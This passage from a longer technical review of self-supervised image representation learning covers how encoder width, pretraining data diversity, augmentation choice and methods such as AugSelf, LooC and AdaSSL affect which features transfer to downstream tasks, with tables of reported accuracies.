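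The same quantity gives a guarantee for learning from few labels. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the representations of $m$ labelled examples per class and assigns each new input to the class with the nearer average. Luthra and colleagues prove that its expected error is at most

$$1 - B + \frac{r-B}{m} + \frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}$$

The first term reflects the part of the task that the representation fails to capture, and the other two reflect the difficulty of estimating averages from few examples. With ten features, $B = 0.9$ and 100 examples per class, the bound is 0.19, which is useful because guessing gives an error rate of 0.5. With five examples per class, the bound is 1.93, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. Widening the representation can loosen the bound, because each added feature that is irrelevant to the task increases it by $1/m$.

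The bound is also loose. When $B$ is 0.5 or less, it cannot guarantee better accuracy than guessing, however many labels there are, though the classifier often does better. For example, $B = 0.5$ when the task is to spot cats with at least two of the three properties and the encoder keeps only shape and texture. Given enough labels, the classifier is right whenever the two attributes agree and half the time otherwise, so it errs on a quarter of the cats, while the bound on its error stays above one half.

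### Tests on face photographs

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory mainly on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained two encoders on CelebA, one with VICReg and one with W-MSE, which whitens the codes explicitly. They also used three encoders that had been pretrained on ImageNet, one each with VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden image regions. For each encoder, they ranked directions in the feature space by stability, using augmented pairs without labels. They then kept the top $r$ directions, whitened them and measured $B$ for each attribute on images sampled so that both answers were equally common.

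The 40 attributes differed greatly in $B$. The easiest came close to $B = 1$ at moderate widths, while the average stayed lower. Over a broad range of widths, the trained encoders captured more than a randomly initialised network of the same design.

To check the formula for directional spread, the researchers estimated $B$ on one half of the data and measured the spread on the other. The predicted and measured spreads agreed over more than two orders of magnitude. This agreement shows that the estimates carried over to new images, but it gives no evidence about which features training selects, because the formula follows from algebra for any whitened features, including those of an untrained network.

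Few-shot errors fell as $B$ rose and never exceeded the bound. For the male/female attribute and the W-MSE encoder, the bound was 0.490 with one labelled example per class, 0.253 with five and 0.161 with 500. Three earlier bounds never fell below 2 for this attribute, even with 500 examples. With one example per class, the new bound can drop below 1 only if $r = 1$, and a value of 0.490 then requires $B$ to be about 0.81. The most stable direction in this encoder's features must therefore align closely with this label.

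In a more direct test of the role of stability, Luthra and colleagues computed $B$ from all of an encoder's features, and again from only those directions whose stability was at least a thousandth of the highest. For the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, this cut-off kept 763 of 2048 directions for VICReg, 806 of 2048 for Barlow Twins and 263 of 1280 for I-JEPA. The median difference in $B$ across attributes was below 0.05, so the labels depended mostly on the more stable directions. For the VICReg encoder trained on CelebA, the cut-off removed only two of 2048 directions, so the two values of $B$ were almost certain to agree closely.

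Even this test is limited, because the researchers ranked directions within what each encoder had already learned. It cannot detect a stable feature of the photographs that an encoder failed to learn. The theory assumes no such failure, since it describes the population optimum, which is the solution that perfect training would find with unlimited data and no restriction on what the encoder can compute. For a real network, the product of shape and texture might be harder to learn than colour, for instance, and the network might learn colour first.

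The exact formulas also require whitened features and balanced yes-or-no tasks. Luthra and colleagues relax the whitening requirement for an objective, similar to those of VICReg and Barlow Twins, that penalizes departures from whitening with strength $\gamma$. The best encoder still selects the same $r$ eigenfunctions, but it gives eigenfunction $j$ a variance of $1 + \lambda_j/\gamma$, so more stable features have larger variance. A simplified version of BYOL's prediction task also selects the same features, but neither extension covers InfoNCE.

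### Widening the encoder

In the theory, $r$ is the width of the output on which the loss acts. In a real network, this is the projection head's output, not the encoder's. The encoder's width usually comes from networks designed for training on labels, such as ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2048 features. In *A surprisingly simple technique to control the pretraining bias for better transfer*, Bordes, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) varied the encoder's width from 512 to 32,768 by changing the last block of a ResNet-50, without changing the head. They pretrained the networks on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data and tested the frozen features with linear probes. The table shows some of the accuracies. EuroSAT is a set of satellite photographs sorted by land use.

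| Pretraining | Test data | 512 features | 2048 features | 32,768 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet | 61.85% | 66.28% | 71.08% |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 77.04% | 80.92% | 85.08% |
| SimCLR | EuroSAT | 87.26% | 88.52% | 91.68% |
| Class labels | ImageNet | 76.24% | 75.47% | 74.69% |
| Class labels | CIFAR-10 | 77.19% | 82.84% | 89.38% |
| Class labels | EuroSAT | 84.46% | 88.82% | 95.92% |

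SimCLR, VICReg and BYOL improved with width on all three datasets. The widest network trained on labels was 1.6 percentage points worse than the narrowest on ImageNet, the task it had trained for, but 12.2 points better on CIFAR-10. A wider representation gives the probe more weights to fit, but that alone cannot explain the pattern, because when the probe was trained on only 1% of the ImageNet labels, widening made the label-trained network 8.5 points worse and SimCLR 6.5 points better.

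Bordes and colleagues suggest that a narrow layer forces a network to become invariant to whatever is not required for its training task. To illustrate this, they trained a diffusion model to generate images from a representation, then compared several images generated from the same representation. With 512 SimCLR features, the shadows, some of the colours and the direction an animal faced varied. With 32,768 features, the pose, the shape and a similar range of colours stayed constant, which suggests that the wider representation had retained them.

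The narrow network's invariance can also be an advantage. On a test that pastes objects onto random backgrounds, the label-trained network with 512 features was 70.7% accurate, versus 62.5% for the one with 32,768. Ignoring backgrounds helps a network recognize objects in unusual places, though it would presumably hurt scene recognition.

Width also helped when the training batches were unrepresentative. Bordes and colleagues filled each batch with images from only eight ImageNet classes instead of sampling evenly from all 1000. This lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 14.1 points with 512 features but by only 7.5 with 32,768. They suggest that accuracy fell because losses like SimCLR's tend to spread each batch evenly over the available codes. If a batch contains only a few classes, separating its images requires features that vary within a class, and in a narrow encoder these can displace the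 features that identify the class.

### Why width helps

The researchers widened the encoder but kept the head and its output the same size, so the loss acted on the same number of features. This makes it hard to explain these gains by a wider encoder reaching further down the ranking of eigenfunctions. Bordes and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is easiest to follow for a head with a single linear layer. If the encoder outputs $D$ features and the head reduces them to $K$, the loss can change the encoder's output only along the $K$ directions that affect the head's output. In the simplest case, with a linear encoder and a frozen head, the other $D - K$ directions keep their random starting values. They act as a random projection of the image, and so preserve information about it that the loss cannot remove.

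This explanation predicts that a narrower head will help, and it did in SimCLR networks with 32,768 encoder features. Accuracy on ImageNet was 67.4% with a linear head of 32 outputs, 65.3% with one of 16,384 outputs, and 46.7% with no head. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of over 8000 species, accuracy was 27.8%, 23.9% and 4.1%, respectively.

Untouched random directions may contribute to the gains from a wider encoder, but something else must contribute as well. With evenly sampled CIFAR-10 batches, the width of a linear head made no consistent difference, and changing the width of a nonlinear head's first layer did not help either. In both cases, a wider encoder still improved accuracy.

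Some of the rise in the table reflects information that became easier for a linear probe to use, not information newly retained. A three-layer network trained on the same SimCLR features did far better than a linear probe when the encoder was narrow, and the gap shrank considerably as the encoder widened. The narrow representation thus contained class information that the linear probe missed, much as a two-dimensional code for the cats contains the product of shape and texture without giving it a dimension of its own.

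A larger last block also gives the network more weights, which could have helped by itself. But with VICReg training, a ResNet-50 with a wide output beat much deeper and wider ResNets with the usual output width. With class labels, bigger networks helped but wider outputs did not. All these experiments used ResNets, so it is unclear whether transformers, now the more common design, respond in the same way.

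### Adding more varied data

A wider encoder can represent more features, but broader pretraining data also adds features that compete for the available width. *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses this competition in a linear model. In the model, augmentations completely redraw some features, and training discards those. Augmentations leave all the other features unchanged, so which of these the encoder keeps depends on how much each one varies across the pretraining data.

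The model has $T$ tasks, each with its own kind of data. All tasks share $s$ features, and each also has $r - s$ private features, which are zero in the data of every other task. Each feature has a weight of at most 1 in the representation, and the squared weights sum to at most $r$, which limits the total squared weight but not the number of dimensions.

Suppose that there are four tasks with ten shared features, and that each task has ten private ones, so that $r = 20$. An encoder pretrained on data from one task gives all 20 of its features full weight. An encoder pretrained on an even mixture has 50 features to accommodate. The ten shared features get full weight, because they vary in all the data, and the remaining budget of 10 is spread over 40 private features. Each private feature has a squared weight of one quarter, so it appears at half its normal size. In general, Shi and colleagues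 find that the shared features get a squared weight $\alpha$ and the private ones get

$$\beta = \min\left(1, \frac{r - \alpha s}{T(r-s)}\right)$$

Small features make learning harder when labels are scarce. A linear classifier can compensate for a halved feature by doubling its own weight, but it needs more labelled examples to learn large weights reliably. If shared and private features are equally numerous and matter equally to the label, Shi and colleagues' upper bound on the error is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{T}$ than the bound for an encoder pretrained on the target task alone. Errors in the model shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the specialised encoder's bound takes on the order of $T$ times as many labels. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors could differ by less. The specialised encoder has a worse problem on the other tasks, because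 it gives their private features no weight, which no number of labels can make up for.

Captured posterior energy does not measure this kind of handicap, because rescaling the features leaves $B$ unchanged. In the linear model, whitening the features on unlabelled data from the target task would remove the handicap. A low linear-probe score after broad pretraining can therefore mean that the relevant features are present but small, rather than dropped by a cut-off at $r$.

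Cutting or shrinking features is sometimes the right choice. Li, Sen and Adlam (2024), in *Understanding Optimal Feature Transfer via a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Analysis*, calculate the best representation for a family of downstream regression tasks with few labels. Depending on the conditions, it either selects some features and drops the rest or only weights them, with a sharp transition between the two. They also find that supplying exactly the features that generated the labels is not always optimal.

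### From one dataset to four

To test the trade-off, Shi and colleagues pretrained small ResNets with MoCo v2, a contrastive method that stores earlier images' codes to use as negatives. They began with CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as the target task, CIFAR-10. Then they added photographs of house numbers, traffic signs and finally ImageNet images, training a new network each time. Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 76.4%, while average accuracy over the four pretraining datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%. They found similar trends with other contrastive methods, and when they started from ImageNet's birds and added vehicles, cats and other classes.

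A separate comparison on CIFAR-10 included fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 88.41% | 93.58% |
| + house numbers | 85.18% | 93.35% |
| + traffic signs | 82.07% | 93.42% |
| + ImageNet images | 75.64% | 92.92% |

Broad pretraining lowered accuracy by 12.8 percentage points without fine-tuning, but by only 0.7 with it. We would expect this if the features for CIFAR-10 were still present but small, since fine-tuning can enlarge them. But the researchers fine-tuned on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, which may be enough to learn missing features from scratch. Adding a contrastive loss on the target images during fine-tuning raised accuracy by a further 0.7 to 0.9 points. Their theory predicts such an improvement, because contrastive training on the target data increases the weight of its private features.

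Each added dataset increased both the variety and the number of pretraining images, so this design cannot separate their effects. In *Multimodality as Supervision*, Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026) kept the number of images and the size of the network fixed. They pretrained networks on images from a single computer-generated house, then replaced more and more of these with images from similar houses. As the number of houses grew, performance fell in the original house and rose in 100 unfamiliar houses. In another experiment, pretraining on as many as 3000 similar houses still did not match pretraining on the test house itself.

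The networks were trained to predict hidden parts of images, depth maps and other kinds of data from the visible parts, not with a contrastive objective. They still showed the trade-off after fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning nearly removed it for Shi and colleagues. The difference may be due to the labels. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled images from the target dataset. Singh and colleagues used labelled images from other houses, so fine-tuning could not recover features specific to the test house.

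Some additional data helped even the specialised network. Singh and colleagues tested how well it labelled each pixel by object type, scoring the overlap with the correct regions from 0 to 100. Pretraining on data from the test house alone gave a score of 50.2. Adding the images later used for fine-tuning, without their labels, raised the score to 57.0, although those images came from other houses. They suggest that including these images in pretraining made the later fine-tuning more effective.

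## What the choice of paired views removes and how training can keep it

The choice of training pairs determines which features stay the same within a pair. Random crops change an object's position, random tints change its colour, and pairs of video frames differ in whatever moved between them. Two encoders trained on the same photographs with different pairs can therefore suit different tasks. Ericsson and Gouk (2021) tested this in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* by changing only the augmentations used in pretraining.

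### Two families of augmentation

Ericsson and Gouk pretrained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with MoCo v2. They trained the Default network with the usual mixture of crops, horizontal flips, colour jitter (random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue), conversion to grey, and blur. They trained the Spatial network with only the crops and flips, and the Appearance network with only the colour jitter, grey conversion and blur.

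To measure invariance, they altered 1000 photographs in 18 ways and compared each network's features before and after. One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if the alteration leaves the direction of the feature vector unchanged. The other was Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary and is low when the alteration has little effect. They also compared real photographs of the same object or scene under different conditions. The table gives some of the cosine similarities.

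| What changed | Untrained | Default | Spatial | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Hue | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Conversion to grey | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Viewpoint (real photographs) | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Exposure (real photographs) | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Each specialised network was the most invariant to its own family of changes, and Default usually fell in between. None of the three had trained on rotated images, so invariance to crops and flips extended to rotation. Invariance also carried over to real changes of viewpoint and exposure. But the families overlap somewhat. When a spotlight moved around an object, the Spatial network's features changed less than the Appearance network's, perhaps because moving the light hides parts of the object much as a crop does.

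Training on paired views can also make a network more sensitive to a feature. The Spatial network was more sensitive to hue than an untrained network, presumably because colour was one of the easiest ways to match two crops.

In a further test, Ericsson and Gouk used a nonlinear regression to predict the positions, rotations and colours of objects in computer-generated scenes from the features. They scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variance explained. For the colour of the spotlight, $R^2$ was 0.91 with the Spatial features and 0.22 with the Appearance features. For the colour of the object, it was 0.93 and 0.56. The Appearance features did better on the object's rotation, at about 0.8 against 0.65. Because the regression was nonlinear, the low score for the spotlight suggests that the encoder's output had lost information about its colour. But the regression still explained more than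 half of the variance in object colour using features from a network trained to ignore colour.

### Which tasks gained and lost

Ericsson and Gouk then froze the networks and trained linear models for six tasks. Three tasks are object classification (CIFAR-10, Caltech-101 and Flowers), two are locating facial landmarks (300W and CelebA), and one is estimating an athlete's pose (Leeds Sports Pose). The scores below are accuracies for the classification tasks and $R^2$ values for the others.

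| Features | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 | Flowers | 300W | CelebA | Sports pose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Default | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Appearance | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Spatial + Appearance | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
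| All three | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Three Default networks | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The mismatched networks did badly on some tasks. The Appearance network did no better than an untrained one on Flowers, where colour matters, and the Spatial network did worse than an untrained one on 300W. The Appearance network beat Default by a wide margin on 300W, which supports the claim that the standard augmentations suit object recognition at the expense of locating things.

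The evidence on the other position tasks is weaker. Appearance was only slightly ahead of Default on CelebA and behind it on sports pose. The Spatial network scored nine points below Default on Flowers, so sensitivity to colour does not guarantee success on a task that needs colour. The network may have relied too much on colour and too little on shape, which is the shortcut that colour distortion blocks in SimCLR.

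Ericsson and Gouk also joined the features of several networks end to end (last three rows of the table). Joining the Spatial and Appearance features repaired their worst failures, but the average was still below that of Default alone. Joining all three gave the best average, 0.71. Part of this gain came from using three networks, because three separately trained Default networks reached 0.69. The rest came from 300W, since both three-network combinations average 0.73 without that task. Joining opposite invariances therefore protects against a serious mismatch more than it improves results in general, and it requires three pretraining runs and three encoders at test time.

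### When stricter invariance improves transfer

More invariance can help when it suits the tasks. In *ArCL*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) note that contrastive losses average over augmentations, so a network can achieve a low loss while handling a few rare augmentations badly. They construct an example where the average mismatch between views can be made as small as desired, but a classifier's error still varies greatly across augmentations.

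Their remedy is to draw several views of each image and use the two with the least similar codes as the positive pair. They took a MoCo network that had trained on ImageNet for 800 passes and trained it for 100 more with either the ordinary loss or the new one. With four views, the new loss raised average accuracy on nine other datasets from 72.3% to 74.4% with linear probes, and from 83.7% to 86.6% with fine-tuning. Averaging over all pairs of the extra views did not produce this gain, so seeing more augmented images cannot alone explain it. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.6% to 69.4%.

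All nine datasets are recognition tasks, and Default did well on such tasks for Ericsson and Gouk. But they include Flowers and a collection of food photographs, where colour matters, and accuracy rose on both. The least similar views may differ mainly in their crops, in which case the stricter loss would add little pressure to discard colour. The projection head can also discard colour while the encoder keeps it. Whatever the reason, stronger alignment during pretraining does not always make the encoder less useful on other datasets.

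### Removing a feature some of the time

*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2023) argues that invariance cannot be the only purpose of augmentations. Researchers could make a network completely invariant to colour by converting every image to grey, but most prefer random colour changes because later tasks may need colour. Complete invariance to brightness would be worse. Repeated brightening turns every photograph white, so a network whose output never changed with brightening would have to give all photographs the same code.

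Tamkin and colleagues see augmentations as a way to counter feature suppression, in which a network fails to learn a feature because an easier one already makes the loss low. When an augmentation hides the easy feature in some views, the network has to learn other ways of matching them.

Suppose that every cat has its own exact shade, and that training turns each view grey with probability 0.2. Both views keep their colour in 64% of pairs, so learning colour still helps the network match them. In the other 36%, colour alone leaves many candidates, so learning shape helps too. If training turned every view grey, the network would still learn shape, but learning colour would not help it match any pair.

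Ranking features by stability gives the same answer for colour. If a feature records a view's colour and is zero for grey views, its correlation between partners is 0.8 when a fifth of the views are grey. This would place colour between shape (0.90) and texture (0.49) in the earlier example with three attributes, so an encoder with room for two features would keep it. If every view is grey, the feature is always zero and the encoder cannot keep colour.

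To test the idea, Tamkin and colleagues laid a simple shape, a set of digits or a set of letters over CIFAR-10 photographs, so that each image had two labels. They trained SimCLR on these images, hiding the overlay in a varying share of the views. The more often they hid it, the better a linear probe recognised the photograph. At moderate rates, probes recognised both well. An audio version, with spoken digits over background noise, showed a similar trade-off.

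They also tested a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter images to make matching as hard as possible within a limit on total pixel change. It scribbled on digits and drew marks over letters without being instructed to, and these changes often made the overlay unrecognisable. The table compares linear-probe accuracies after training with the standard augmentations and with the viewmaker's.

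| Training images | Photograph, standard | Photograph, viewmaker | Overlay, standard | Overlay, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 86.2% | 84.5% | – | – |
| With shapes | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With digits | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| With letters | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The viewmaker did slightly worse than the standard augmentations on plain photographs. It did better when an image had two features to learn, although with letters it improved only the learning of the overlay. On CelebA's 40 facial attributes, the average F1 score (from 0 to 1, penalising both misses and false alarms) was 0.509 with the viewmaker and 0.334 with the standard augmentations. The experiments that varied only how often the overlay disappeared are cleaner evidence, because the viewmaker's alterations differ from the standard ones in many ways.

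Tamkin and colleagues also prove that, in a linear network, adding noise to one feature makes the next training step improve the others more. The result holds if the network has partly learned the noisy feature, has not yet learned the others well, and has small weights. The proof covers only a single step, but simulations of full training runs agreed with it. The result also applies when the noise replaces the feature completely. Removing a feature every time would therefore help the others too, so the reason to remove it only sometimes is to keep that feature.

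This qualifies Tian and colleagues' advice that, when the task is known, views should share only the information the task needs. When an encoder has to serve many tasks, an augmentation can be useful even if it sometimes destroys each task's label.

### Captions as a second view

A photograph and its caption can also form a positive pair. CLIP and similar methods train an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that each photograph matches its own caption better than the captions of other photographs. The caption works like a very strong augmentation, since a caption such as "A cat asleep on a sofa" leaves out the coat colour, the direction the cat faces and the pattern on the cushions. Researchers have less control over what people mention in captions than over how strongly an augmentation distorts colours.

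Suppose that half of all cats are ginger and half are grey, and that one caption in five mentions the colour. A caption then carries an average of 0.2 bits about coat colour, so storing colour in the image code improves the training objective only a little, as with colours that two views only partly share. Storing a detail that captions never mention doesn't improve it at all. The similarity score also penalises storing colour, because in four pairs out of five the image code would contain something that the text code cannot match.

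Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, point out that the mismatch also varies from pair to pair. A detailed caption may fit only one photograph, while a short one fits thousands. The usual similarity scores assume that every pair has the same amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods unable to represent this uncertainty often discard information the two views do not share.

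Their experiments did not use captions, but pairs of different photographs of the same person raise a similar problem. A celebrity in CelebA may smile in one photograph and not in the other, and smiling is one of the dataset's 40 labeled attributes. With strong augmentations, an InfoNCE network trained on two copies of one photograph had an average F1 score on these attributes of 0.597 at the encoder and 0.569 at the output of the projection head. Training on two different photographs of the same person lowered these scores to 0.578 and 0.494, so it removed much more detail from the head than from the encoder.

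One response is to use the caption during training to select what to extract from the image, as in a 2024 method by Lavoie and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite. One caption can then select the sofa and another the cat, so the encoder learns more varied features than it would if a single image code had to match both captions. But this does not protect details that no caption mentions.

### Predicting how two views differ

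Artificial augmentations change images in ways that are known exactly. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues use this information for a second training task, in a method called AugSelf. They began with a test in which stronger colour jitter left less information about an image's colours in the representation and lowered accuracy on images of flowers and food.

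Training without negatives also favours invariance. SimSiam, like BYOL, trains a predictor to predict the code of one view from that of the other. The best prediction is the average code over all augmentations of the image, and the remaining error is the variance of the code around that average, so the loss falls as the code varies less with the augmentation.

AugSelf works as follows:

1. Draw two sets of augmentation settings, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, and use them to make views $v_1$ and $v_2$ of one image.
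2. Compute the ordinary loss, for example that of SimSiam or MoCo.
3. Give both representations, $f(v_1)$ and $f(v_2)$, to a small network $\phi$ for each type of augmentation, and train it to predict how the settings differ.
4. Add the prediction errors to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ordinary}} + \lambda \sum_{a} L_a\big(\phi_a(f(v_1), f(v_2)),\, \omega^{a}_{\mathrm{diff}}\big)$$

For a crop, the target is the difference in position and size. For colour jitter, it is the difference in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first view has a hue setting of 0.7 and the second 0.2, the target is 0.5. If the encoder discards colour, the best prediction is always zero, which gives an average squared error of 1/6 when the settings are uniformly random. To improve on this, the encoder has to record how each view looks. The prediction networks use the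 encoder's output directly, so the encoder can keep colour while the projection head removes it for the ordinary loss.

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues predicted only the crop and colour settings. The table gives linear-probe accuracies without and with AugSelf. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Pretraining | Flowers | Food | CIFAR-100 | Car models | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
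| SimSiam on STL-10 | 59.2 → 72.2% | 34.0 → 41.6% | 54.9 → 58.7% | 16.9 → 21.2% | 26.1 → 33.2% |
| SimSiam on ImageNet100 | 88.1 → 90.7% | 61.5 → 65.6% | 66.3 → 70.3% | 48.2 → 47.5% | 48.6 → 49.8% |
| MoCo v2 on ImageNet100 | 82.4 → 85.7% | 59.4 → 60.8% | 61.6 → 63.9% | 33.9 → 37.4% | 41.2 → 39.5% |

Accuracy rose in 20 of 22 comparisons with SimSiam and MoCo, and in 9 of 11 with networks trained on class labels. Training on class labels puts similar pressure on the encoder because every altered copy of an image gets the same label. The gains were largest for the small networks trained on STL-10. Even with the extra colour information, their accuracy on STL-10 itself rose slightly, from 85.2% to 85.7%.

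In a more direct test of colour, a linear probe predicted which of six possible orders an image's red, green and blue channels were in. AugSelf raised its accuracy from 24.7% to 60.5%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. AugSelf also reduced the error in predicting bounding boxes around birds. It therefore made information about both colour and position easier to read from the features.

AugSelf needs no additional views and adds little computation to training, but the researcher must still choose which augmentation settings to predict. When Lee and colleagues trained networks only to predict whether one view was a mirror image of the other, or how much blur each had, the features performed worse than an untrained network's on flowers, food and indoor scenes. The method also needs augmentations whose settings can serve as targets, so it can't use captions and is hard to use with alterations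 made by a generative network.

### A separate space for each augmentation

Training can use separate embedding spaces for sensitivity and invariance to colour. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduces Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), which gives each protected augmentation its own embedding space and computes all the spaces from the output of one shared encoder.

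Suppose LooC is trained to preserve the information that colour jitter and rotation would otherwise remove. It makes a query view of a photograph and three more views to compare with it. The first has new settings for both augmentations, the second keeps the query's colour setting but has a new rotation, and the third keeps the rotation but has a new colour setting. In the general embedding space, the contrastive loss pulls all four views together. In the colour space, it pulls the query towards the view with the same colour setting and pushes it away from the other two, even though they come from the same photograph. The colour space must therefore encode colour and can ignore rotation, while the reverse is true of the rotation space. After pretraining, the user can keep just the shared representation or, in a version called LooC++, join all the embedding spaces.

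Lee and colleagues compared LooC's published results with their own. The table gives accuracies for the shared representation, with the change from each method's own MoCo baseline in brackets. The Flowers test gives the classifier five labelled examples per class.

| Method | Views per image | ImageNet100 | Bird species | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LooC, colour | 3 | 81.1% (+0.1) | 40.1% (+3.4) | 68.2% (+0.3) |
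| LooC, rotation | 3 | 80.2% (−0.8) | 38.8% (+2.1) | 70.1% (+2.2) |
| LooC, both | 4 | 79.2% (−1.8) | 39.6% (+2.9) | 70.9% (+3.0) |
| MoCo with AugSelf | 2 | 82.4% (+1.4) | 37.0% (+4.8) | 81.7% (+3.2) |

The changes in accuracy are more informative than the accuracies themselves, because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce LooC's baseline on birds and flowers. Both methods improved accuracy on those tasks, but LooC needed an extra view for each protected augmentation, and protecting both augmentations reduced its accuracy on ImageNet100. LooC also requires a contrastive loss, because its spaces depend on pushing some views of the same photograph apart.

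Later methods keep the separate spaces but relax how LooC makes its views. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) does this for music, where shifting a recording's pitch, for example, hides its key. The method applies augmentations at random and records which ones each view received. In the space that protects a given augmentation, two views of the same recording count as a match only if neither received it. If both did, the method assumes that their random settings differ and doesn't count them as a match, which avoids making extra copies with shared settings. In another variant, Zhang and Ma (2022) add augmentations one at a time and apply a contrastive loss at several depths of the encoder. According to *InfoNCE* (2024), an analysis of that loss, Zhang and Ma conjecture that this imposes different invariances at different levels.

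These methods aim for a degree of equivariance, meaning that the representation changes predictably when the input does. A more direct approach is to give the predictor a description of the augmentation. For example, the predictor receives the representation of a photograph, along with the information that the second view is redder, and has to produce the representation of the redder view. The encoder can then keep colour without being penalised for the difference. Like AugSelf, this requires knowing what changed.

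### Pairs that differ in unknown ways

Two photographs of a cat taken a minute apart come with no record of what changed. Zhang and colleagues propose AdaSSL, which infers the change from the pair itself. If the cat is asleep in the first photograph and standing in the second, an ordinary loss favours a code that omits posture. AdaSSL adds a variable $r$ that can encode the change to standing, and uses it to edit the first photograph's code before comparing it with the second's. Both codes can therefore include posture and still match after the edit.

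The danger is that $r$ might simply contain the whole second code, and the encoder would then have nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues start from an identity for mutual information:

$$I(f(x); f(x^+)) = I(f(x), r; f(x^+)) - I(r; f(x^+) \mid f(x))$$

The first term on the right rewards a code and message that together identify the partner. The second charges for whatever the message reveals about the partner beyond what the first code already shows. In the variational version, AdaSSL-V, one small network infers $r$ from both codes and another tries to predict it from the first code alone. The loss is

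$$L = L_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}\big((x, r), x^+\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(r \mid x, x^+) \,\Vert\, p(r \mid x)\big)$$

The last term measures how far the two networks' distributions for $r$ differ, so it penalizes values of $r$ that are hard to predict. A sparse version, AdaSSL-S, instead penalizes the number of non-zero entries in $r$, on the assumption that only a few things change between natural views.

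Zhang and colleagues first used computer-generated images of a teapot, with ten properties such as position, lighting and hue. They used probes on the output of the projection head to predict these properties. InfoNCE with ordinary augmentations reached an average $R^2$ of 0.34. With pairs of images that differed in only some properties, it reached 0.82, and the best version of AdaSSL-V raised this to 0.93. A rival loss that learns a separate weight for each component of the code also reached 0.82 on the same pairs. In principle, such weights can exclude a feature that changes between views from the similarity score, but because they are fixed, they cannot adapt to changes that vary from pair to pair.

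The gains on real faces were smaller. The table gives average F1 scores for CelebA's attributes at the encoder's output. The last row uses the true differences in attributes instead of the inferred $r$.

| Training pairs | Method | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one photograph | InfoNCE | 0.270 | 0.597 |
| Two photographs of one person | InfoNCE | 0.547 | 0.578 |
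| Two photographs of one person | AdaSSL-V | 0.578 | 0.601 |
| Two photographs of one person | True differences supplied | 0.682 | 0.678 |

AdaSSL-V made up the loss in score from using natural pairs, but with strong augmentation it scored barely higher than ordinary training on copies. The gap to the last row suggests that $r$ failed to capture much of what had changed between the views. The first row also matters for interpreting the viewmaker's result on the same attributes, because varying the strength of hand-designed augmentations changed the score more than replacing them with a viewmaker did for Tamkin and colleagues. However, the two studies used different training set-ups.

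AdaSSL needs no labels for the changes, but it needs natural pairs, which the researchers found here using the celebrities' identities. It also adds several small networks and a penalty strength $\beta$ to tune. The sparse version failed when combined with BYOL, lowering the score from 0.547 to 0.452 with weak augmentation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the negatives in InfoNCE push the network to make good use of $r$, and that BYOL has no such pressure. They have not yet tested AdaSSL on transformers, or on captions and video collected from the web.

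### A separate encoder for appearance

*Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) goes further than LooC by training two encoders, one for content and one for style. Its main application is weather. A network that recognises cars should ignore rain, but one that estimates how slippery a road is needs to detect it.

ST-STORM trains by repainting photographs:

1. Split the unlabelled images at random into groups, usually two, and take an image $x$ from one and an image $y$ from the other.
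2. Extract the layout of $x$ with a content network and the appearance of $y$ with a style encoder, which summarises textures and colours at five scales.
3. Generate an image with the layout of $x$ and the appearance of $y$. A discriminator judges small patches for realism, and a further loss checks that the new image has the style of $y$.
4. Reconstruct the original appearance from the repainted image, so that the layout has to survive.
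5. Hide part of the style summary and predict it from the rest. This favours regularities, such as the general look of rain, over the position of each drop.
6. Train the content encoder with a contrastive loss that treats repainted copies as positive pairs, which makes it ignore style.

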